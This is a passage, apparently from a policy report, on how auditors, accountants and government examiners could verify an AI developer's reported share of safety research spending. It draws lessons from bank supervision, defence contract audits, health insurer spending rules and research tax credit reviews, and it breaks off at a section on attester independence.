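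Classifying finished research should be easier than judging whether a model is dangerous, because the auditor can read about experiments that have already been run. But METR mostly started from a written argument that Anthropic had prepared, while a spending audit would start from millions of log entries. Most of the errors would be in entries that no written argument covered.

### Skills and credentials

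Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. They expect some organisations to lack part of this expertise, and suggest that those organisations subcontract or form consortia. They do not list accounting, which is reasonable because they designed their audits for safety and security risks. An auditor who met every requirement might therefore still be unable to tell whether a developer had priced its chips correctly.

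They also propose an accreditation programme with tiered certificates and speciality endorsements. Until someone builds it, the nearest formal rules are in ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. It applies to organisations that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard Anthropic is certified under, and adds to the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Certifiers must define the knowledge each role requires and show that their people have it. An audit team must collectively understand AI technology, its risks and the management standard.

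An accreditation body can check certifiers against these rules, whereas the accountants' attestation standards mostly leave a firm to judge its own competence in the subject. But the rules are for auditing management systems. A team might be competent to check that a developer has a process for approving AI projects, yet be unable to tell whether a particular experiment was safety research.

Individuals can also earn credentials in AI auditing or governance.

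| Credential | Intended for | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced in AI Audit, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors | People who already hold an audit qualification | AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit tools and techniques |
| AI Governance Professional, from the privacy association IAPP | Legal, privacy and compliance staff, among others | Laws and frameworks, and how to govern AI during development and use |
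| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor, from various training bodies | Auditors of management systems | How to plan and lead an audit against the standard |

These credentials are useful evidence that someone knows AI vocabulary and how an audit works. None of them requires a candidate to determine a training experiment's purpose from its code or to calculate the cost of an hour of chip time. Many researchers who could determine the experiment's purpose have no audit credential.

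### Costs, evidence and staff numbers

A technical auditor could probably catch most of the $200 million of relabelled product research, which is a large advantage over an accountant working alone. But the same auditor might miss an equally large error in the price of chip hours. In the first year of the example, a researcher could have confirmed every chip hour used for safety experiments and still accepted the inflated price.

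Compute is also only part of the spending. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing power than training the most advanced models, so a share of compute does not directly measure the total effort. To verify salaries and grants, auditors must examine payroll records and contracts, which few machine-learning researchers are trained to do.

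Technical auditors also lack common rules on how much evidence is enough. METR assessed the February report under its own headings, including analytical rigour and adequacy of information, and tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on non-public evidence. These are good practices, but another evaluator could choose different ones. Solaiman warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues add that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts and can substantially influence an assessment's timing and scope. Under a spending law, one developer might pass after 15 interviews while another has to produce the code for 500 jobs.

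Expert time may be the most immediate constraint. METR is embedded at Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also covered Google and Meta. METR's study at Anthropic took about 140 working days. If an expert needed a day to classify each selected job, the same effort would cover about 140 selections, and the estimate of the mislabelled $200 million would be uncertain by about $41 million either way. The developer first claimed to have exceeded the minimum by about the same amount. Experts would have less to read if some selections came from the same large project, but having a second expert check every decision would double the reading.

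AI could do much of the reading. IT之家 reported that Anthropic measured how much of its research AI was carrying out by having its own model, Claude, examine about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records, and having a separate Claude grader rate them. An auditor could have a model classify every research job in the log, then have experts check a random sample to estimate how often the model was wrong. This would be much cheaper than having people read everything. But the auditor should be careful about relying on the developer's own model, and the developer may refuse to let a competitor's model read its code. An open-weight model running on the developer's premises might be acceptable to both, if it was good enough.

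Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. More staff and better tools would not have fixed METR's check of Anthropic's compute, because METR had access only by agreement and Anthropic could change the plan. The staff shortage might ease as more evaluators enter the field, but the lack of authority would remain for any technical auditor whose access depends on the developer's consent, unless a law required the developer to open its logs.

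## What government examiners can and cannot verify

Anthropic dropped METR's check of how it divided its compute. An examiner, meaning a government employee with legal power to inspect a firm's records and question its staff, could have ordered the company to hand over the logs. But examiners would also have to understand the logs and act on what they found, and the record in banking, defence contracting and health insurance suggests that neither is guaranteed.

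### How examination differs from attestation

Accountants call their most thorough attestation engagement an examination, but a government examination is different. An attester usually has a contract with the developer and tests a claim the developer has made. A government examiner works for the regulator and does not need a claim to test. The examiner can demand records, question staff and, directly or through the regulator, order the developer to correct problems.

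Examiners concentrate on whatever they think is riskiest, so a lack of criticism is not equivalent to a clean audit opinion. They also tend to report only to the regulator and the firm. American bank examiners' findings are confidential, and the bank may not publish them without permission. This confidentiality makes sense because a published warning could start a run on the bank.

However, an examination is less useful to outsiders if its findings stay secret. Suppose an examiner found that the developer in the worked example had a safety share of 6.8 percent, not the 10.4 percent it reported, and the developer privately agreed to spend more the next year. Investors and rival developers would still believe the 10.4 percent figure. A spending law could prevent this by requiring the regulator to publish the corrected share while keeping the evidence confidential.

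### Standing supervision of large banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigns a dedicated team to each large bank it supervises. The team meets managers regularly and reads the bank's internal risk reports, so it does not have to relearn the business at every inspection. It also examines particular subjects, such as whether the bank could pay depositors who wanted their money back.

In a "horizontal" examination, examiners ask the same questions at several banks and compare the answers. Such comparisons would be particularly useful for safety spending. If one developer counted half of a post-training run as safety work, while four others counted a sixth of similar runs, an examiner would know to look into the first developer's figure. Outside auditors would struggle to make that comparison, because each developer's contract would normally stop them from using its records to check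 a competitor.

Every year, supervisors rate a large bank's capital, liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals and other payments) and governance. When they find a fault, they can issue a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is more urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". If the problems are serious enough, supervisors can move to an informal enforcement agreement called a memorandum of understanding, and then to formal orders.

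### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had all of this supervision by the time it failed in March 2023. Its assets had grown from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, mostly through uninsured deposits from technology companies and their investors. The bank put much of the money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and California's bank regulator closed the bank the next day.

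The Federal Reserve (2023) then published a review of its own supervision that included examination material that would normally stay confidential. Its staff wrote the review in less than seven weeks and with hindsight, but it gives an unusually full account of what examiners knew and when.

| Date | What the examiners did |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated the bank satisfactory overall and strong on liquidity |
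| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, but put off a downgrade for governance |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank's management and overall ratings |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on interest rate risk, after noting weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022 |
| March 2023 | Still had the memorandum of understanding in draft when the bank failed |

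The bank failed sixteen months after the liquidity findings. Supervisors considered a lower governance rating in late 2021, but decided they needed more support because their colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* calls the approach "too deliberative" and too focused on gathering further evidence.

For an examiner, DeAngelo's two probabilities therefore need a third:

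P(corrected in time) = P(discovers) × P(reports, given discovery) × P(corrected in time, given report)

An examiner that discovers 80 percent of errors, formally reports three quarters of those and gets half of the reported errors corrected in time has corrected only 30 percent of all errors in time. A delay would be less dangerous for a safety share than for a bank, because an examiner could still correct the figure a year late. But the developer would have spent the money on something else by then, and research done the following year might come too late for the models it was meant to make safer.

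The examiners also missed problems in how the bank managed its liquidity. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, one person typically covered liquidity, interest rates and investments together while the bank was in the programme for smaller banks. These examiners consistently approved of the bank's liquidity management. In August 2021, a larger team with more specialists examined it and found basic faults, including failures to meet guidance that applied to banks of any size. The larger team had much the same legal powers as the earlier examiners, so its greater expertise and time probably explain most of the difference.

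People still disagree about why the supervisors were slow. The 2023 review partly attributed the delay to a policy shift after 2018 that emphasised reducing the burden on banks and made staff feel they needed more proof. A second review, by the consulting firm Starling, rejected that explanation in September 2026. According to Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, Starling concluded that staff knew or should have known about the weaknesses by March 2022, and that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk being wrong. The Federal Reserve has not released the full report. Members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had already written to the Federal Reserve to question Starling's ties to the official who led the earlier policy shift. But both reviews found that supervisors had enough information to act sooner.

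A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) offered another explanation, that examiners had focused on compliance processes and immaterial risks. The bank's open findings give this some support, since only seven of the 31 concerned liquidity or interest rates, while at least a dozen concerned computer systems and data. An examiner of safety spending could make the same mistake by filing many findings about timesheets and project codes without challenging a $200 million misclassification.

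Examiners' priorities also change with the government. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the two bank regulators told their examiners in August 2026 to focus on material financial risks. The Federal Reserve has cut its supervision division by about 30 percent, though it now requires examination teams to tell its leaders every month about any matter they were unsure whether to act on. A future administration could weaken the examination of safety spending in similar ways without changing the required share.

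### Defence contractors' research costs

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), part of the US Department of Defense, regularly has to decide what a piece of research was for, which bank examiners rarely need to do. The agency calls its staff auditors, but they are government employees with a right to see contractors' cost records. They advise the officials who decide what the government will pay.

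Defence companies carry out some research that no contract requires, known as independent research and development, and recover part of its cost through the overhead they charge on government contracts. This gives them a reason to mislabel contract work as independent research. Suppose a company has agreed to build something for a fixed price and discovers that it needs $20 million of extra engineering. It would normally have to absorb the loss, but if it records the work as independent research, it can spread the cost across its other contracts and get some of it back from the government. Payment records alone would not reveal the mislabelling, because the engineers and their hours are real.

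In 2003, Northrop Grumman agreed to pay $60 million to settle allegations against Newport News Shipbuilding, which it had bought two years earlier. The government alleged that the shipbuilder had charged it for designing commercial oil tankers by calling the work independent research.

Other disputes are about what the rules mean. The rocket-motor maker ATK Thiokol classified the cost of developing an improved motor as independent research, although it needed the motor to fulfil a commercial contract. The government objected that work required by a contract could not be independent. In 2010 a federal appeals court sided with the company because the contract did not specifically require the development work. Contractors and examiners still disagreed about such rules after decades of applying them, so new criteria for AI safety spending are unlikely to settle every case either.

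DCAA's staff are mostly accountants, and they can ask Defense Department engineers for help with technical questions, much as some tax agencies pair scientists with accountants. But the agency's best-documented failures were in ordinary auditing. In 2009 GAO reviewed 69 DCAA audits and related assignments and found serious faults in 65. Auditors had tested too little, supervision was poor, and in some cases the auditors' independence was in doubt. DCAA withdrew 80 reports in connection with GAO's work. The 69 assignments came from offices across the country but were not a random sample, so the failure rate may not apply to the whole agency.

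GAO blamed managers who put the number of audits ahead of their quality and saw the agency's job as helping the department award contracts. A year earlier, it had found that one office agreed in advance with a major contractor to limit the scope of an audit. These auditors were under pressure from colleagues who wanted contracts signed, even though they did not depend on contractors for their fees. A government eager to buy or promote AI could put similar pressure on examiners of AI developers.

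### The minimum share for health insurers

American health insurers already have to meet a minimum spending share, and federal examiners check it. Under the Affordable Care Act, an insurer must spend at least 80 percent of its premiums on medical care and improving the quality of care, or 85 percent if it insures large employers. This percentage is called the medical loss ratio. In simplified form:

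medical loss ratio = (medical claims + quality improvement) / (premiums − taxes and fees)

An insurer that falls short owes its customers the difference. Suppose it collects $1,000 million in premiums after taxes and fees, pays $790 million in claims and reports spending $10 million on quality improvement. Its ratio is exactly 80 percent, the minimum in this example. If an examiner finds that $4 million of the quality improvement spending was office rent and executive pay, the ratio falls to 79.6 percent and the insurer owes $4 million. The actual calculation averages three years and adjusts for small insurers. Insurers have paid more than $10 billion in rebates since 2012.

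Under the rules, a quality improvement activity must aim to improve health in ways that can be measured objectively, and it must be based on accepted medical evidence or practice. Activities designed mainly to control costs do not count, even if patients also benefit. Criteria for safety research would need a similar rule for work that improves both safety and the product.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the examinations, publishes reports on them. In proposing tighter rules in 2022, the health department described what examiners had been finding:

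- Some insurers counted a share of general overhead as quality improvement, including rent, human resources, marketing, executive salaries and even company parties.
- Some paid bonuses to doctors or hospitals that had nothing to do with the quality of care, which moved surplus premiums into medical spending and avoided rebates.

The department allowed only directly related costs to count as quality improvement and required bonuses to depend on measured clinical results. It estimated that the limit on overhead alone would be worth about $50 million a year to customers. An AI developer could inflate its reported safety spending in similar ways, by charging part of its headquarters costs to the safety team or making a large December grant to a friendly nonprofit.

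Examiners needed no medical judgement to find most of these errors, and the amounts in dispute were small. Insurers have typically reported less than 1 percent of premiums as quality improvement spending. Claims make up nearly all the rest of the numerator, and there is a bill for each treatment. In 2018 the health department decided that tracking quality improvement spending was hardly worth the effort, and let insurers claim a flat 0.8 percent of premiums for it without records. A federal court struck down that option in 2021.

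A flat allowance would be useless for a safety share, because almost the whole figure depends on what counts as safety. The rebate is a better model because it is proportionate to the shortfall and goes to the people the rule is meant to protect. A developer that underspends on safety could similarly pay the shortfall to outside safety research, much like the donations the AI Futures Project would allow.

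### Which work governments do themselves

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and radio devices. It found that public bodies generally do more of the work themselves when a few firms dominate an industry and its audits are "critical", meaning that a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, checking is costly and the information is sensitive. For instance, the US government is heavily involved at every stage of checking aircraft safety but leaves most testing of radio devices to private bodies.

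For AI, they recommend that governments take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could do most checks of company governance, which rely more on documents. A safety spending audit involves both kinds of work. By the same reasoning, private accountants could check the costs, while government examiners would be better suited to classifying experiments, which requires access to sensitive code. This would be practical because there are few leading developers.

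Stein and colleagues also estimated how many people a government might need, by scaling staff numbers in other fields to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, which they put at $25 billion.

| Regime | Public auditing staff | Scaled to the AI industry | Technical specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
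| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

The study concludes that a country such as the United States could need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI. It calls its estimates rough, and some look fragile. It scales 40 nuclear inspectors up to as many as 2,000 only because the industry used for scaling is so small. The figure for company accounts must also leave out most of the PCAOB, which has employed hundreds of people. More importantly, the study provides evidence about when governments choose to do their own checking, but it does not measure how well any of the regimes works. The DCAA shows that governments can do this checking badly.

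### Volume and competence

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed in August 2026 that the government examine AI developers from the start. The proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government teams would test their models, and a standing oversight team based on the Federal Reserve's bank supervision would inspect their safety practices.

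The government would do all of these examinations in the first phase. In the second, each developer would also choose an accredited private verifier for each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. In the third, private verifiers would do most of the examinations, with the developer choosing one verifier for each area and the government assigning another. The government would move an area to a later phase only after certifying that enough accredited verifiers existed, and would always do some examinations itself. It would also keep deciding whether a developer's safety framework was good enough, while private verifiers would check only whether the developer had followed it.

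The blueprint would require some of the data needed to calculate a safety share, though it does not propose one. Developers would report quarterly on how far AI was automating their research, including the share of compute used for autonomous work in each of four categories. One category covers safety, evaluation and oversight. An examiner would have to decide whether the developer had put its automated experiments in the right category, which is most of the work of classifying safety spending.

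ARI expects private verifiers to become necessary mainly because of "volume, not competence". It thinks the government can maintain deep expertise but probably could not continuously examine every developer in every area as the number of developers grew.

The DCAA's history shows that audit volume can be a problem. After GAO's criticism, the agency did fewer, more thorough audits, and by 2011 it had a backlog of about 25,000 contractor cost claims. In 2017 Congress told the Defense Department to use private auditors as well. But the DCAA dealt with thousands of contractors, while ARI's blueprint would cover only a handful of developers.

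Checking safety spending would probably take a manageable number of examiners. In the earlier example, estimating the mislabelled compute to within $20 million meant examining almost 600 selected jobs. If an expert needs a day for each job, examining six developers would take about 3,600 expert days a year. That is 16 or 17 people working 220 days each, or about 33 if a second expert checks every decision. Governments would also need accountants to check payroll, grants and the total research budget, but they already know how to recruit them.

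Finding and keeping the 33 experts would be harder. The main federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year, while Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised research jobs with salaries above $300,000, not counting shares. Stanford University's AI Index reported that only 0.7 percent of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities went into government in 2021, while about 65 percent went into industry. More graduates may have wanted government work, since agencies had few suitable jobs to offer.

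Higher pay does not guarantee enough examiners either. The Federal Reserve's regional banks are not bound by the main federal pay scale, yet the team supervising Silicon Valley Bank had only 15 of its 20 approved staff in December 2022, a year and a half after the Federal Reserve approved the posts. Bank examiners are also much easier to find than people who can tell from training code whether an experiment was about deception.

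There is also evidence that governments can attract such people. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and built a technical staff of more than 100. It offers interesting work and unusual access to models, but developers grant that access voluntarily, so its researchers lack an examiner's powers. A US federal recruitment drive hired more than 200 AI specialists within about a year of an October 2023 executive order. But many federal employees can be dismissed easily in their first years, and the government's mass dismissals in early 2025 removed some of the new recruits.

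ARI's claim is therefore too optimistic about competence, at least for the first phase, when no private verifier would be there to catch what the government missed. The blueprint partly accounts for this by calling for dedicated funding and special hiring powers, perhaps like those of a national laboratory. If each of the 33 experts cost $1 million a year, the total would be $33 million, less than 0.06 percent of the combined research budgets of six developers spending $10 billion each. A levy on the developers could easily cover this, but Congress would have to let the agency pay examiners several times what other federal employees earn, and keep paying them after public interest in AI safety had faded.

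## Attestation shared between accountants and engineers

A safety share combines costs, which accountants can check, with judgements about research, which they mostly can't. A law could let an accounting firm hire a technical expert and sign for the whole figure, or it could have an accountant and a technical auditor issue separate opinions, each covering only what they understand. Accounting firms routinely use outside experts. Separate opinions are rarer, though Canada and Australia divide their checks of research tax credits in a similar way.

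### How an accountant relies on an expert

Auditors regularly hire experts to value property, estimate pension liabilities or measure oil reserves. For audits of US public companies, the PCAOB's *AS 1210* covers experts ("specialists") from outside the audit firm. AS 1210 would not apply directly to an attestation of safety spending, which would not be a financial statement audit, but the American attestation standards have similar requirements.

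The partner in charge first assesses the specialist's qualifications, reputation and experience of the type of work, and may not use a specialist who lacks the necessary skill. The two then agree who will test the company's data, who will evaluate its assumptions and methods, and what the specialist will report. The partner later checks that the report's conclusions follow from the specialist's work and fit the other evidence. If they don't, the partner or the specialist has to do more work.

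AS 1210 treats a specialist's objectivity as a matter of degree. An auditor can use a specialist who has business ties to the company, but must then test the data, assumptions and methods more extensively. If the specialist has very little objectivity, the auditor must evaluate the work as if the company's own specialist had done it.

The standard also treats information technology as part of auditing, so someone who tests whether the chip logs are complete would probably count as an ordinary member of the audit team, while someone who decides what an experiment was for would count as a specialist. The same machine-learning researcher might do both jobs, with different rules applying to each.

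The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) is stricter about objectivity. Its *Revisions to the Code Addressing Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025) applies to most assurance work for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so a report on a developer's 2027 spending would be among the first affected. The accountant must ask the expert to disclose in writing any financial interest in the company, any conflict of interest and any past or current engagements. The request also covers the expert's employer and, for financial interests and conflicts, immediate family.

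In audits of listed companies and other public interest entities, the accountant must also ask about matters such as loans, gifts, former jobs at the company and public statements in its favour. In an attestation of safety spending, the accountant would only have to consider asking about them. A spending law should make these questions compulsory, because many people who can read training code have worked for an AI developer.

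An accountant who cannot determine whether an expert is competent and objective may not use the expert's work. The accountant can be unable to determine this if the law prevents the expert from answering the accountant's questions, or if the expert's employer refuses consent. IAASB (2026) has added a similar ban, previously only implied, to ISAE 3000 and to its standard on agreed-upon procedures.

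An accounting firm that hires an expert remains responsible for the opinion it signs, and the partner must decide whether the expert's work is good enough to support the conclusion. A regulator could therefore question that one firm about the whole safety share, including the part its accountants understood least.

### When the accountant cannot judge the expert's work

An accountant can check that a petroleum engineer has the right qualifications and has estimated reserves before. AI safety research has no equivalent licence or professional body. IESBA acknowledges that emerging fields may have few experts and no professional standards, and suggests considering the expert's experience in a similar or established field. An accountant might therefore accept someone who had published research on training language models. That publication record would be reasonable evidence that the expert could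 read an experiment, but only weak evidence of being able to classify it correctly.

IESBA also warns about accountants who cannot understand or explain an expert's findings, or who feel pressure to defer because the expert seems authoritative. The accountant can consult another qualified person or have a second expert repeat the work. But under IESBA's rules, the accountant should also consider whether two experts would be likely to produce materially different results, as they might for research that mixes safety and product work.

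If the accountant cannot resolve the disagreement, the honest choices are to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. The firm could instead choose an expert whose view suits the client. IESBA treats promoting an expert with a known bias as a threat to the accountant's objectivity, but a developer could influence the choice less visibly by recommending several experts who are all generous in classifying mixed projects as safety spending.

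Auditors also make simpler mistakes when using experts' work. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025), written by its inspection staff, describes auditors who filed a company specialist's report without evaluating it further. Other auditors tested the financial data that specialists had used but not the company's geological or engineering data. The staff do not say how common these failures are. An attestation of safety spending could fail in the same way if the accountant tested the ledger and the expert read the code, but neither checked the logs linking recorded spending to experiments.

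### Research tax credits in Canada and Australia

Canada provides more than C$3 billion a year in research tax incentives to over 20,000 claimants. To qualify, a company must have tried to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty through systematic investigation. It can then claim certain costs of the work, such as wages and materials.

The Canada Revenue Agency gives every claim an initial technical and financial review. In a fuller review, a research and technology adviser decides whether the work qualifies, and a financial reviewer decides which costs the company can claim. According to R&D Partners, a Canadian consultancy, the agency is more likely to select a claim for fuller review if its technical description and finances do not quite match. Comparing the two can therefore help examiners decide which claims to examine before anyone has read the research closely.

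The Canada Revenue Agency's *Claim Review Manual for Research and Technology Advisors* requires the advisor and the financial reviewer to coordinate every review and document their relevant discussions. The agency's *Financial Claim Review Manual* also requires the financial reviewer to coordinate the review plan with the advisor. The advisor then writes a report explaining the facts behind each decision, and a manager approves it. The financial reviewer needs those decisions to work out the costs.

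Suppose the adviser accepts two of the five experiments in a project. The financial reviewer cannot simply allow two fifths of the cost, because one experiment may have used most of the staff. The adviser and the financial reviewer have to establish together who worked on what.

Canada lets companies claim a fixed 55 percent of eligible salaries in place of their actual overheads, so neither reviewer has to work out how much rent belongs to a laboratory. However, this makes salary errors more expensive. If a company wrongly included $40 million of salaries, it would also receive credit for $22 million of overheads.

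Australia divides the work between separate agencies. A company registers its research activities with the industry department, which acts for a statutory board called Industry Innovation and Science Australia. It then claims its spending through the Australian Taxation Office. The board can examine whether the activities qualify, and its findings bind the tax office. The tax office checks whether the company spent the money and whether it spent it on the registered activities.

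This arrangement settles who has the final say, but companies can receive money before anyone has examined their research. The tax office paid Auctus Resources a refund, and the innovation board's predecessor later found that the activities did not qualify. The tax office had to go to court to establish that it could recover the money, and won on appeal in 2021. Under a safety spending law, a regulator might similarly accept an accountant's opinion in March and receive the technical auditor's objections in October. It would be safer to require opinions from both before deciding that a developer had complied.

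A 2016 review for the Australian government recommended re-examining the two-agency model as part of improving the programme's administration. In 2017 the agencies jointly warned companies against claiming ineligible software and construction activities. Software and construction projects can contain a small amount of genuine research within mostly ordinary business activity, as can post-training for a commercial AI model.

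Neither country appears to publish figures on how often its technical and financial reviewers disagree, or how many bad claims get past both. Their systems show that governments can divide this kind of work on a large scale, but not how accurate the results are. These systems also rely on examiners with legal powers and on definitions that tribunals and courts have interpreted over many years. A private accountant and a technical auditor would have to agree by contract on much of what these officials can require by law.

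### Conflict-minerals audits

In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some companies would also need an audit under government auditing standards. Accountants could perform it as either an attestation or a performance audit, while other qualified auditors could perform it only as a performance audit.

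The auditor had to decide whether the company had designed its investigation in line with a recognised framework and whether it had carried out the steps it described. Both professions could do this work because the rule did not require the auditor to determine where the minerals came from, which was the hardest technical question.

For AI, the equivalent would be an audit of whether a developer had a sound procedure for classifying projects and followed it. Like a test of the controls over project codes, this audit would not show that the classifications were right. Companies investigating minerals could also use guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, but there is no equivalent guidance for safety research.

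About 1,300 companies filed conflict-minerals reports in 2014, the first year, but only a handful included an audit. That April, a federal appeals court had ruled that the government could not force companies to state that their products had not been found to be conflict free. SEC staff then said they would expect audits only from companies that voluntarily called a product conflict free. Too few audits followed for a useful comparison of accountants with other auditors.

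The low take-up is still relevant because, if a law required attestation only when a developer advertised its safety share, developers could avoid the cost by not advertising it.

### Experiments with mixed teams

Assurance of companies' greenhouse gas reports offers better evidence on how accountants and technical experts work together. An assurance team needs to understand industrial processes and emissions measurements as well as ordinary controls and records.

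*Examining the Performance of Multidisciplinary Greenhouse Gas Assurance Engagement Teams* (Ekasingh, 2015) reports a controlled experiment in which accountants and non-accountants who worked in assurance were asked to identify how an emissions statement might be materially wrong. The experiment compared "nominal" teams, whose members worked separately before the researcher combined their answers, with "interacting" teams, which discussed the task together, and teams that relied on review.

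Accountants and non-accountants found different kinds of risk, which supports including both. But discussing the task did not help, and the nominal and review teams performed about equally well. Ekasingh suggests that the interacting teams may have lost some of the benefit of their different knowledge while trying to reconcile their views.

People who do this work tend to think discussion helps. *The Effect of Diversity and the Mediating Role of Elaboration* (Ekasingh, Simnett and Green, 2019) examined practitioners' recollections of past engagements. *Comments of the AFAANZ Auditing and Assurance Standards Committee* (Hay, Harding and colleagues, 2023) summarises the study as finding that teams needed to communicate effectively about their different perspectives to benefit from their diversity. The studies do not necessarily conflict, because people may need discussion to complete an engagement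 even if it does not help them list risks. But recollections are weaker evidence of performance than an experiment, so an accountant and a researcher attesting to safety spending should probably write down their concerns separately before they meet.

In a different experiment, *Biased evidence processing by multidisciplinary greenhouse gas assurance teams*, Kim, Green and Johnstone (2016) tested whether members of mixed teams give each other's evidence the right weight when judging whether a misstatement is likely. According to Hay and colleagues, a committee of accounting academics, the study found that auditors may rely too heavily on the conclusions of people with greenhouse gas expertise. A reviewer could reduce or worsen the team's bias, depending on the reviewer's own expertise.

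Auditors can also accept an expert's answer while ignoring its limits. Griffith (2014) tested how auditors used valuation specialists' work on a biased estimate. Auditors who considered the client less credible made good use of the specialists' caveats, while those who considered the client more credible discounted them and judged the estimate more reasonable.

In an attestation of safety spending, a technical expert might write that a project was probably safety research, but that the developer had withheld the results of several experiments. An accountant who trusted the developer could record the project as safety research and disregard the warning. To prevent this, the published report should state the expert's conclusion and its limits in words the expert has approved.

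None of these studies involved AI research, and attesters may behave differently when they risk losing a client. Still, the experiments suggest that an accountant can choose an excellent expert and then misuse the expert's work, a problem that credentials cannot solve.

The professions may also compete over who leads. From 2007, the Australian government tried to register accountants, engineers and environmental auditors for mixed teams that would check emissions reports. Xu and Andrew, in *Competing for the leading role*, report that the government favoured putting accountants in the top category, especially those from the four largest firms. Engineers and environmental auditors objected that this was biased, while accountants argued with the government about how much responsibility team leaders should bear. Xu and Andrew conclude that the classification scheme essentially failed to meet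 its original purpose.

Whether an accountant or an engineer leads matters less if the rules require the team to have the expertise the leader lacks. AUASB's *Assurance Engagements*, Australian guidance that covers emissions schemes, requires the leader to be satisfied that the team or an outside expert has it. The guidance also recommends a peer reviewer while the market is immature. Early attestations of safety spending would benefit from one too, preferably from the profession that isn't leading.

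### Who would sign for the $1,040 million

Suppose the developer hires an accounting firm and a technical auditor to issue separate opinions on its $1,040 million. They could divide the most important parts as follows.

| Part of the claim | Accountant signs for | Technical auditor signs for | Error that could fall between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff costs | Employment and pay | Whether the projects were safety research | Staff worked on a different project |
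| Compute for safety experiments | Price of chip time | Hours used and purpose of the experiments | The price was for a different kind of chip |
| Post-training run | Cost of the whole run | Which training examples concern safety | The developer divided the cost by the wrong measure |
| Total research budget | Agreement with the company's accounts | Classification of jobs in the research log | Research was recorded outside both |

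In the post-training run, two correct opinions could support a false figure. The accountant confirms what the run cost, and the technical auditor confirms that half of the examples dealt with harmful requests. The developer then multiplies the cost by one half, a step neither opinion covers, and gets $240 million, three times what it would get by allocating the cost by chip time.

Something similar can happen with the price of compute. An accountant might correctly calculate that an hour on the developer's newest chips costs $2, and the technical auditor might correctly count 150 million hours of safety experiments. Multiplying the two gives $300 million. But if 60 million of those hours were on older chips costing $1 an hour, the true cost was $240 million. To avoid this error, someone has to match the hours on each type of chip to that chip's price.

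For staff costs, the attestation has to establish that people worked on the projects they charged their time to. The accountant can confirm that a researcher earned $500,000 and charged the year to an interpretability project, and the technical auditor can confirm that the project was safety research. Both can be right even if the researcher spent the year improving a coding assistant, so one of them needs to compare the time records with the researcher's code and experiments.

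Errors in the total budget are easy to miss because each attester may think the other is looking for them. If the developer recorded $500 million of research as a cost of serving customers, its true research budget would be $10.5 billion and its legal minimum $1,050 million. The developer would then fall short even if every dollar of the $1,040 million was real safety spending.

In the United States, the lead auditor of a group of companies can state that another accounting firm audited a particular subsidiary, and take no responsibility for that part. This works because the subsidiary's figures are added to the rest of the group's. An accountant and a technical auditor cannot divide responsibility for most of a safety share this way, because it comes from multiplying the accountant's figure by the technical auditor's.

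Separate opinions also make it harder to control the overall error. If each attester tolerates an error as large as the developer's $40 million margin, both could give clean opinions while the developer overstated its safety spending by $80 million, leaving a true share of 9.6 percent. They would have to divide the tolerance between them, and at $20 million each, the earlier sampling formula would require each attester to test 156 selections from the ledger, up from 78. They could share a sample, but each would still have to examine every selection in it.

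Separate opinions from accountants and engineers can supply the evidence for a safety share, but someone has to attest to the share itself. That signatory should test the links between the ledger, the logs and the research, apply the rules for dividing costs, and set one limit for the combined error. An accounting firm could do this with a technical expert, or a technical organisation could do it with an accountant if it worked under suitable assurance standards. A regulator could also combine the opinions itself, as the Canada Revenue Agency combines its reviewers' findings, if it had the power to question both attesters and see their working papers.

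## Independence of the attester

The attester may find that $200 million of the developer's $1,040 million in reported safety spending is product research labeled as safety. Reporting this would put the developer in breach of the law. DeAngelo's second probability, that an auditor reports an error after finding it, depends heavily on what the attester stands to lose by reporting.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

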